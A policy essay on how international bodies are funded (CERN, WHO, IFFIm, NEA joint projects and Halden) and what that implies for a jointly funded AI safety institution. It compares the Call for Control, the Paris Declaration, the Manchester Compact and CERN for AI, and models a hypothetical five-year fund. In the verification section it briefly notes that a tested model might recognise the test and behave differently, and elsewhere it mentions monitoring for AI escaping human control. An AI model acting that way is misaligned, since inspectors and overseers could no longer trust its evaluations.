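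Hansard (1987) records that a British research council paid the country's CERN subscription out of its own grant, which left less for other research at home. CERN also set its dues in Swiss francs, so a fall in the pound raised Britain's bill. The dues shifted these pressures from CERN to other British scientists, who had the expertise to argue against the subscription.

Britain couldn't reduce its share alone, so it proposed an outside review to find savings for every member. CERN's council agreed and gave the job to a group under the French physicist Anatole Abragam. According to the resolution in Hansard (1986), the group's task included advice on "value for money at alternative levels of funding". The group's interim findings in June 1987 were severely critical of CERN's management, accounting and personnel policies. But according to Turney, in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify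 Savings*, they didn't identify cash savings that would persuade Britain to stay.

On 15 December 1988 the education secretary, Kenneth Baker, announced that Britain would remain a member of CERN because it had made enough progress on the reforms. He told Parliament that CERN still had more to do to reduce the cost to its members (Hansard, 1988). A member that gives notice leaves CERN at the end of the following year, so Britain announced its decision about two weeks before the deadline for giving notice to leave at the end of 1989.

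Britain's right to leave gave it enough influence to get a review of the whole laboratory, and the dues kept CERN running during the years of review and reform. Britain stayed, though it did not get all the savings it wanted. But CERN was building a machine that no member could have afforded alone, and leaving would have hurt Britain's diplomatic relations across Europe. A new AI testing body would give a dissatisfied member much less reason to stay.

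Dues don't guarantee a steady budget either. In 2010, after the financial crisis, CERN's council cut members' contributions by a total of 135 million Swiss francs over five years, as *CERN Approves Revised Plan* (2010) reports.

### The World Health Organization without the United States

Around 1970, dues supplied roughly three quarters of the WHO's money. From the 1980s its members refused to let dues grow faster than inflation, and later they refused to let dues even keep pace with it. Voluntary contributions, most of them earmarked, kept rising, and by 2020–21 dues covered only about 16% of the budget. Each of the 194 members had one vote, but the largest voluntary funders had far more influence over which programmes had the money to operate.

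In May 2022, after the Covid-19 pandemic had exposed the problem, members decided to raise dues in steps to half of the core budget by 2030–31. That decision doesn't bind later assemblies, because members still have to approve each step as part of a two-year budget. So far they have approved a 20% increase for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27.

The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, paying about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, of which only around a fifth was dues. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered a withdrawal, which took effect on 22 January 2026. In the order, he accused the WHO of mishandling Covid-19, failing to reform and yielding to political influence from member states. He also complained that the United States paid far more than China.

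When the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave with a year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations for the current year. The United States left after the notice year still owing about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, and nobody could enforce the obligation even though it was clear.

The United States had been paying more than $600 million a year, and the remaining members covered only part of the loss. In May 2025 they approved the second rise in dues, worth about $90 million a year without the American share. China promised $500 million over five years, and other governments and foundations pledged roughly $200 million at the same meeting. Spending cuts made up much of the difference. Members cut the WHO's planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and by November 2025 the WHO expected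 to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026.

The WHO gives its members detailed accounts and programme reports, but an epidemic it prevents is as hard to see as an AI accident that never happens. Better reporting probably wouldn't have kept the United States in, since the dispute was largely about politics and fair shares. Higher dues might not have either, but they would have left the WHO less dependent on voluntary money that any other large funder could withdraw without notice.

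### Borrowing against future aid

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) turns promises of aid into money that Gavi can spend at once. A donor government signs a legally binding agreement to pay fixed sums, often for 20 years. IFFIm sells bonds to investors, gives the proceeds to Gavi, and repays the investors as the donors' payments arrive. The World Bank manages its finances. IFFIm's first bond raised $1 billion in November 2006, and its donors, the largest of which is Britain, have since pledged roughly $9 billion.

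Suppose a government promises $10 million a year for 20 years, or $200 million in total. If investors want 4% interest, those payments are worth about $136 million today:

10 × (1 − 1.04⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 136

The other $64 million is the cost of having the money early. In practice, IFFIm borrows less than the full present value so that it can still repay investors if something goes wrong. Getting the money early can be worth the interest, because a child vaccinated this year is protected for years and doesn't infect others.

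A government that stopped paying would break a contract that bondholders rely on, and might have to pay more to borrow. Britain kept paying IFFIm in 2021 while severely cutting other aid programmes. Under the contracts' one exception, donors pay less if countries that Gavi supports fall into long-term arrears with the International Monetary Fund. Partly because this made the payments uncertain, the European Union's statistical office let governments wait to count each instalment as spending until they paid it, which made the pledges much easier for finance ministries to accept.

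Donors have seats on Gavi's board and can see how many children it has vaccinated. But they give up their strongest form of control, the ability to withhold money, because Gavi may have spent the money many years before the last instalment is due. They would still owe that instalment if the vaccines had been useless. Later governments also have to pay without getting anything new to announce.

Borrowing would make sense for AI safety research if work done before models become more dangerous were worth much more than the same work ten years later. But it would be reckless if nobody could tell whether the work was any good. Vaccines had been shown to work before the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) began borrowing, whereas most alignment methods have not.

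### The Nuclear Energy Agency's joint projects

The closest precedent for shared AI safety research is probably the joint projects of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which is part of the OECD. Since 1958, regulators, government laboratories and companies have used them to share the cost of safety experiments. They have studied how molten fuel damages a reactor vessel, how smoke spreads between rooms, and how operators respond to alarms. Much of this work concerns accidents that the funders hope will never happen. Members have completed close to 60 projects, according to the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects*.

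A joint nuclear safety project usually begins when an organisation that runs a test facility wants others to share the cost. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has a committee and outside experts examine the proposal, then invites countries to join. The host typically pays half, according to the agency's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012). If too few others want to pay, the project doesn't start. Members know how much they will pay and for how long, but they can still adjust the experiments as results come in. Some projects leave one or two tests for members to choose near the end.

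Members' commitments to FIDES-II, a current project that tests fuel and materials in several countries' reactors, have little legal force. The initial members were 28 organisations from 14 countries and the European Commission. They agreed to take part until March 2024, then unanimously extended the project to March 2027. The terms published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency are not an international agreement, and they let a member leave with six months' notice. A member also has to leave if its legislature doesn't provide the money and it can't find another source. If a member breaks its obligations and doesn't correct this within 60 days of a formal notice, the others treat it as having withdrawn.

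Members nevertheless committed almost the same total for the second three-year period as for the first. The table gives some of the payers.

| Payer | First period | Second period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | €1.83 million | €2.01 million | +10% |
| Électricité de France | €1.45 million | €1.45 million | None |
| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority | €1.08 million | €1.08 million | None |
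| Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory | €0.77 million | €0.77 million | None |
| Spain's energy research centre, CIEMAT | €0.61 million | €0.31 million | −50% |
| All members | €13.52 million | €13.59 million | +0.5% |

Two pairs of organisations share a payment, so the full list has 26 contributions. Eighteen stayed the same, seven rose by 10%, and only Spain's fell. These are commitments, which don't prove that everyone paid, and inflation reduced what a flat contribution could buy. Still, every funder on the list renewed, and AI safety funders have hardly begun to face this kind of decision.

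Members normally decide by consensus. If they can't agree, those that supply at least two thirds of the money can decide for everyone. American organisations supply about 22% and French ones about 19%, so together they could block a decision that neither group could block alone. Any change to members' contributions or the project's overall purpose needs unanimous approval.

Members also get the results before anyone else. In FIDES-II, outsiders have to wait until nine years after the agreement took effect, unless the members choose a different period. For NEA projects, they typically wait until three years after the project ends. A member that leaves keeps its access to earlier results but normally gets no new ones. A country can therefore use the research without paying, but perhaps not in time for its next decision about a reactor.

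Organisations that particularly want an experiment form a core group, contribute extra money or facilities to it, and own the results. All other members may use the results in their own research. A funder can so get more of the work it wants without earmarking its payment to the common fund.

A three-year wait would be harder to justify for AI safety methods than for research on fuel rods, which behave much the same three years later. Developers excluded from an AI project might release several generations of models before they could use its safeguards.

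### Sixty years at Halden

The longest-running joint project used a research reactor inside a mountain at Halden, in southern Norway. Seven countries signed the first agreement in 1958, and members have renewed it every three years, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2008). They used the reactor to test fuel and materials, and a simulated control room to study operators and computer systems.

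Norway supplied 35.2% of the Halden Reactor Project's $14.5 million budget in 1994, according to *NRC Plans to Participate in the OECD Halden Reactor Project During 1997-1999* (Taylor, 1996). Japan came next with 8.05%. Full members generally paid in proportion to the size of their economies, but the NRC paid only 5.45% because it took part in just the control-room research. Some money came from supplying the reactor's steam to a nearby paper factory.

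Members had a lot of influence for a small contribution. The staff asked them every year what research they needed. A board on which each full member had a vote approved the programme and budget. A member could also pay for a private project and decide whether to share the results.

Travers's 1999 case for renewal began with uses the NRC could see in its own work. The agency had drawn on Halden's measurements to update the computer programs it used to check power companies' applications. Research on cracks in reactor parts had helped it estimate how fast the cracks grew, so some plants needed fewer inspections and shorter shutdowns. Because the NRC used the research it funded, its staff could tell whether the data helped them.

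Travers also pointed out that $2.85 million bought access to a $40 million programme. This argument is convenient at renewal because it can be made without any results. It is also weak evidence of value, since the ratio would be the same if all the research were useless. The NRC might never have chosen to buy $40 million of this research on its own.

In the early 1980s the NRC lost interest in fuel behaviour and didn't actively follow Halden's work on it, but the other members kept the experiments going. By the mid-1990s power companies wanted to leave fuel in reactors for longer, and the NRC needed the data to assess whether this was safe. If every member had dropped the research when its own interest faded, the NRC would have had to start much later.

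The members' commitments couldn't keep the reactor open. In 2018 its host, the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), decided to close it permanently. IFE's board concluded that continued operation would create unacceptable business risks, according to World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned*. The members shared the cost of the research programme, but IFE and Norway carried most of the risk of owning an old reactor.

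Some of the work survived because it didn't need the reactor. In 2021, members from 12 countries began a project on people, technology and organisations with a budget of €14.58 million, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*. IFE's *The Halden Project continues* reports that Norway promised 21 million kroner a year for three years, a little over 40% of the total. The fuel research is due to end in 2026, after the remaining tests at a Swedish laboratory. IFE has archived the old data, which other NEA members can ask to use.

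The United States left the WHO in January 2026, but according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2024), the NRC and the US Department of Energy were still signatories of the new Halden project in mid-2026. The sums are small, few voters have heard of the project, and American agencies use the results. Obscurity may help technical work, since politicians gain little by attacking it.

Even customers who are closely involved in research can't always judge its quality. Bellona (2020), an environmental organisation, reported from Norwegian broadcasts that whistleblowers at IFE had raised concerns about tests foreign customers had commissioned at Halden, and that an investigation had found fabricated data in four international projects. According to IFE's *Report on the Halden Reactor investigation*, staff had changed data or test setups and hidden the changes in a way that was very hard to detect.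 The customers had specified the tests and received the data, but they couldn't tell that something was wrong. IFE found no irregularities in the joint programme, though it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

Halden resembles AI safety research in that governments and companies paid together, there were few experts, and success often meant that nothing happened. But nuclear regulators can refuse a licence, so both they and the companies they regulate need data that will stand up to examination. AISI can't stop a developer from releasing a model. Halden also offered equipment that most members lacked, and its measurements remained useful for decades, while many results from AI tests are out of date within a year.

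### Protecting a bad programme

Dues and long commitments protect a bad programme just as well as a good one. This is a serious problem in the earlier model of ten states, because when the states decided after every period whether to keep paying, 93% of the bad programmes and about half of the good ones had lost their funding by the end of the third period.

Suppose the states start with the same odds but commit for three periods and then review all the evidence together. They renew if at least two periods had a visible result, because the probability that the programme is good is then at least 0.91. With one result it is 0.64, just below the 0.67 they require, and with none it is 0.23. Under this rule, 35% of good programmes and 90% of bad ones lose their funding. But the states fund every bad programme for all three periods, instead of an average of 1.4.

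For every 100 programmes, governments that make the commitment fund 56 additional periods of good work and 48 of bad work. A single state would slightly prefer to keep its freedom, because it gains only 0.1 from each unit spent on a good programme and loses 0.2 from each unit spent on a bad one. The ten states together gain 2.8 per unit on a good programme and lose the same 0.2 on a bad one, so they do much better with the commitment. Governments therefore have a reason to bind themselves jointly even when none would do so alone. The answer could change if the numbers were less favourable, for example if a programme could cause harm.

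Reviews have to be scheduled in advance, because a protected organisation has little reason to invite one. Abragam's group criticised CERN's accounting in 1987. Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* reports that in 2001 the laboratory revealed the LHC would exceed its budget by 850 million Swiss francs, and that another outside committee demanded detailed spending records and clearer responsibilities for managers. Both reviews followed a crisis. A regular review in the mid-1990s might have found the weakness before the LHC's costs got out of control, although ITER's experience suggests that finding a problem doesn't quickly solve it.

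The NEA avoids part of this difficulty by letting projects end. A Swedish-based project on the metal tubes that hold nuclear fuel has had five consecutive terms since 2004. One on the behaviour of radioactive iodine ran for three terms and finished in 2018, and several others ran for only one. A shared programme can therefore close without its members having to leave a treaty. Members may have stopped because they had their answer, disliked the work or lacked money, so these endings don't prove that the reviews identified bad research.

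Closing a programme can also destroy equipment and expertise that would be expensive to replace. Part of FIDES-II is developing tests to replace some of what members lost when Halden's reactor closed. A funder should therefore want stronger evidence before closing a unique laboratory than before ending a research grant.

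## Proposals for a jointly funded AI safety body

No AI safety body yet has a shared budget like CERN's or the WHO's, but governments have begun to discuss new institutions. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement urging UN members to consider an international institution for frontier AI. France and Britain followed with their own initiatives, and researchers had already published several plans. Most of these proposals are much clearer about the work than about who would pay for it.

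### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 21 September 2026) proposes that companies test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Its signatories want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

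The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. She noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The Call remains open to other leaders.

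Only five of the International Network's ten members were among the first signatories: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. The other five included the two main government testers, Britain and the United States. Most of the governments that asked for trusted evaluation would therefore have to get it from someone else.

The Call doesn't mention who would pay. Companies could cover mandatory testing of their own models, as drug makers pay for clinical trials. Giving every region access to expertise is harder to finance, because the countries that need it most can least afford it. An international institution would need funding for premises, staff and computers for as long as it existed.

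If the institution were part of the UN, its members might share the cost on the UN's usual scale of dues. The six non-signatories that Stanciuc lists pay well over half of the UN's regular budget, while the 20 countries that signed pay less than a fifth. The signatories could start a body by themselves, but each would have to pay several times its UN share to match the budget of a UN institution.

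The Call also contains no voting rule. Most UN bodies give each state one vote, which would suit small countries that want access to testing, but a government paying a fifth of the budget would probably ask for more influence. The Hindustan Times points out that the statement creates no agency, sets no thresholds and isn't binding, so governments would have to negotiate these terms. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea of an institution, but only member states can agree to fund one.

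### From Paris to Manchester

The Call's first documented follow-up came on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace. The resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) cites the Call and goes further on reporting. Its signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which might hold test tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests.

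A common format would help a funder compare reports, which are now written in different ways. It would also make gaps easier to notice, such as a major model with no entry. But the declaration doesn't define "sensitive" or say who decides what qualifies, so each tester could presumably decide for itself. It also has no clause on funding, although somebody would have to run the repository and check its entries.

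It isn't entirely clear which governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's list, published the next morning, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The declaration was open to new endorsements, so these three may have joined after the first list was published. But new endorsements wouldn't explain why the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a company on the Canadian list. Only the Dutch text includes verification among the urgent priorities.

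OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed the declaration. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

Britain has made the most ambitious promise so far. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in December 2026, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. On 30 November he set out four principles (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026): people should be able to control AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks,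 and AI should benefit the public.

Burnham also offered other countries AISI's expertise, but he mentioned no joint fund. The money he announced was national, another £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Much of that probably overlaps with the package the Treasury announced in October.

Britain's offer of free advice from AISI could weaken the case for a shared budget, because governments that accept it have less reason to help pay for one. A later British government could also withdraw the offer without breaking any agreement. Britain could ask regular users to pay a small fee or send staff. A fee would show whether they valued the help and give them grounds to complain if it stopped.

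Burnham supported his case with a letter from AISI, which wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He had asked AISI to set out its gravest concerns in time for his appearance before a parliamentary committee, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis. The warning may well be right, and AISI stressed how uncertain it was. But a foreign finance ministry might hesitate to rely on a letter that a prime minister had requested for a political occasion.

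The Politico analysis suggests that few people know what form the compact would take. Some British officials expect two stages. The first would set technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. The second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States or China would probably resist. A jointly funded body would fit best in the second stage. It could also start as a smaller group of willing countries, an approach one person familiar with the British discussions favoured for the compact.

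The timetable is slow. G20 negotiators usually settle the outline of a summit agreement at meetings in the winter and March. The next global AI summit is in Geneva in June 2027, and the G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham told the committee that November would be too late to agree safeguards. Money pledged in Manchester would probably not reach national budgets until 2028.

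### The plan for a CERN for AI

Researchers have been more specific about money. The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It responds to a proposal by Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, who later signed the Call. It proposes an institution that would study how AI models work and how to make them reliable, turn promising methods into large systems, develop applications and design hardware.

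The plan would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over the first three years, or at least €10 billion a year. That is well over a hundred times AISI's reported annual budget, because most of the plan is about building advanced AI in Europe. Its aims include safety research, economic growth and less dependence on foreign technology. Spending 1% of the three-year budget on joint safety testing would be enough to fund AISI at its present size for more than three years.

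The institution's core funding would come from the European Union, member countries and selected companies. It would raise more by licensing technology, renting out computing capacity and taking industry funding for particular programmes. The first members would be countries in the European Economic Area and trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of member representatives would have ultimate control, advised by two independent expert boards. One would check that the work served the institution's mission, and the other would advise on when to enlarge or release systems.

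Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the body as an EU joint undertaking, a type of public body that the EU already uses to buy supercomputers with member states. EU money would probably come through the EU's seven-year budget, which would make it more secure than funding that depends on yearly national votes. Contributions from outside the EU would be less secure. The EU shut Britain out of its main research programme from 2021 to 2023, mostly because of a dispute over Northern Ireland.

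This plan has a political advantage over a pure safety fund because governments would get computers, jobs and possibly products. In the earlier model of ten states, this corresponds to a large private benefit, so members might keep paying even if they couldn't judge the safety research. But when money was short, they could cut the safety work first, since it would give them the least to show at home.

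The proposed budget looks smaller beside what companies spend. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, but they reply to pessimists that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made competitive models with relatively few resources. DeepSeek did show that a smaller developer can get close to the leaders, but not that it can stay close. Governments could end up with a project that is too small to build the best models but still costs too much to defend as safety research.

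Critics also doubt the comparison with CERN. Physicists needed one enormous machine that nobody else was going to build, whereas AI companies already own large computers. AI discoveries are also commercially valuable, while the particles found at CERN had no obvious commercial use. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues considered a project modelled partly on CERN that would do only safety research. They warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models, where their work could have more effect. They also warned that companies might refuse to share models with a large international staff for fear of theft.

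A joint laboratory could also add to the risk by training another frontier model. Its supporters can reply that people can't study the most capable systems without having one, and that a public institution would disclose more than a company does. That reply is fairly convincing while companies can withhold models from outside testers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. It would be less convincing if testers had a legal right of access, because they could then study the companies' models without building another.

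### Smaller proposals

Other proposals share parts of this idea. A 2025 blueprint for multinational AI development would also have several countries build advanced AI together, so it raises the same question about how much of the money would go to safety. LaForge and Orr have called on middle powers, countries that have substantial means but are not superpowers, to pool resources for institutes and testing facilities. Their proposal is closer to what most of the Call's signatories need. Germany, Canada and Australia could each afford a competent institute, but many smaller countries could not, and with a shared facility they would not each have to build the same simulated networks.

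A testing facility depends on access to models. Middle powers would have more bargaining power as a group because together they are a large market for AI products. They could require developers to submit models to the shared facility before selling them to public bodies in any member country. Membership would then be valuable even if safety methods were public. However, the requirement could also lead a developer to launch late in those countries, or not at all, which would put considerable pressure on governments to relax it.

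A 2026 proposal would rely mainly on philanthropy to fund monitoring for signs that AI systems are escaping human control. Foundations can pay within weeks and don't face elections. They can also fund a monitoring body that criticises governments, which a ministry might be reluctant to do. But relying on a few wealthy donors is risky. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, had committed about $160 million in grants, including some for AI safety, when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned, and some grantees never received the money they had been promised.

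Philanthropy may be most useful at the start. A foundation could pay for two years of monitoring while governments negotiate their shares of the cost, with an agreed date for them to take over the funding. Without that date, governments would have a strong incentive to let the foundation keep paying.

### Whether verification should come first

Some people would put verification ahead of joint research. If two rival countries agree not to train models above a certain capability, each needs to know the other is complying. Joint research doesn't give them a way to check, and it may even help a rival. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the training method that made chatbots follow instructions, began partly as safety research and then helped make chatbots commercially successful. On this view, governments should first build a body that can inspect data centres and check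 claims about training, and share research once they have some reason to trust one another.

Verification might also be easier to fund than research, because an inspection body could tell its members every year which sites it had visited and whether it had found violations, much as the IAEA does. A research fund might have nothing comparable to report for years. If the main worry is that governments will stop paying, this is a serious argument for starting with inspection.

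The reply is that nobody yet knows how to do much of the inspecting. An inspector would have to find out, without seeing the developer's secrets, what thousands of chips had been computing, and would have to test a model that might recognise the test and behave differently. A treaty cannot rely on inspections until somebody solves these problems. A research fund could also start with whichever countries were willing, whereas verification is of limited use unless the United States and China accept it.

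The history of nuclear test monitoring supports the reply. In 1976, twenty years before the test-ban treaty, governments set up a group of scientific experts in Geneva to study how countries could exchange and analyse seismic data. The group included specialists from both sides of the Cold War and ran trials of a worldwide system. When negotiators wanted a treaty, they already had a working design for much of the monitoring. However, the experts mostly used equipment their countries already owned, whereas an AI group would need access to private models and data centres.

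Joint research could therefore start with verification methods, which do little to help a rival build stronger models and which inspectors would need anyway. The table below compares the proposals that are detailed enough to compare. The last column is an inference from how each proposal would work.

| Proposal | Source of money | Duration | Who sees results | Who decides | If a large funder left |
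|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Not stated | Not stated | Governments would share incident reports | UN members would have to negotiate this | No budget exists yet; a large absentee would raise everyone else's share |
| Paris Declaration | Not stated | Open-ended | The public, for findings that aren't sensitive | Each signatory, for its own evaluations | The repository would lose that country's findings |
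| Manchester Compact | No joint fund announced; Britain pays for AISI | Agreement sought by November 2027 | Developers would disclose risks and incidents | G20 members would have to negotiate this | If Britain stopped funding AISI, other countries would lose its help |
| CERN for AI | EU, member states and companies, plus commercial income | Costed for the first three years | Transparency to the public, with protection for sensitive technology | Board of member countries | Others or commercial income would have to fill the gap |

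### An illustrative five-year fund

The numbers in this design are invented, and no government has proposed it. Eight governments agree to pay a combined £100 million a year for five years, about one and a half times AISI's reported annual budget. The largest, country A, pays £30 million. B pays £20 million, C pays £15 million, D and E pay £10 million each, and the remaining three pay £5 million each.

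Every member pays 70% of its contribution as core funding and may earmark up to 30% for projects that the fund's managers have already judged good enough. If all members earmark as much as they can, the fund receives £70 million in core money and £30 million in earmarked money each year. The managers put £10 million of the core money into a reserve and spend the other £60 million. Member A can choose how £9 million is spent, but it can't control the whole fund.

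To pass, a budget needs the support of a majority of members who together supply at least two thirds of the money. Member A can't block a budget alone, because the others supply 70%, but it can with any one other member. The managers choose individual core projects, so governments don't bargain over each grant.

The public gets a yearly report on spending, staff, projects and which major models the fund tested. Members also get fuller accounts of the findings, except where a developer has refused permission or a method is too dangerous to circulate. The members choose five reviewers with security clearance, who can read everything. None of the reviewers may work for the fund or hold its grants. They report at the end of the second and fourth years on whether the work is sound and whether the fund should continue, change course or close.

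Suppose a new government takes office in A and announces on the first day of year three that it is leaving. The agreement requires a year's notice. If A honours this, it pays £30 million in year three and nothing afterwards. If it doesn't, it stops paying at once, and the other members have no practical way to collect the money. The managers end A's earmarked projects when its payments end, stop adding to the reserve once income falls, and use the reserve to keep core spending at £60 million for as long as they can.

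| Year | Spending if A stays | Spending if A gives a year's notice | Spending if A stops paying at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £90 million | £90 million | £90 million |
| 2 | £90 million | £90 million | £90 million |
| 3 | £90 million | £90 million | £81 million |
| 4 | £90 million | £81 million | £79 million |
| 5 | £90 million | £81 million | £70 million |
| Reserve at the end | £50 million | £8 million | Nothing |

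If A gives notice, the fund loses 30% of its income but cuts its spending by only 10%, and the whole cut falls on A's own projects. If A stops at once, core spending stays at £60 million in year three, then falls to £58 million in year four and £49 million in year five. The managers have time to finish three-year grants and let staff go gradually.

The reserve doesn't increase total spending. A fund without one would also have spent £410 million, with £100 million in each of the first two years and £70 million in each of the last three. Members give up £20 million of early work to make the later cut less sudden. That trade is good if an unfinished project is worth much less than a finished one, and poor if early safety research is especially valuable.

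The others could also pay more, but a 10% increase from all seven would raise only £7 million a year. A bigger danger is that some of them also withdraw. If B gives notice at the same time as A, income falls to £50 million a year after year three. Even if the managers spend the entire £30 million reserve over years four and five, they will have only £65 million a year, 28% less than planned.

The review panel may be the best protection against B leaving just because A did. The experiment by Potters and colleagues suggests that B has less reason to copy A if it knows what the work is worth, and the panel reports just before A announces its departure. If the panel has found the work good, B has some reason to think that A left because of politics or cost. If the panel has found the work poor, A may be right to leave, and the members can close the fund before spending the remaining money. This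 depends on B trusting the five panelists, whose evidence it can't read in full.

The design does not protect access to models. A reserve can replace A's money for a while, but if A is the United States, it can also tell developers to withhold their models from foreign testers, as it did for a few weeks in June 2026. The fund might then have £60 million a year for its core work, but its testers would have only older and open-weight models to examine.
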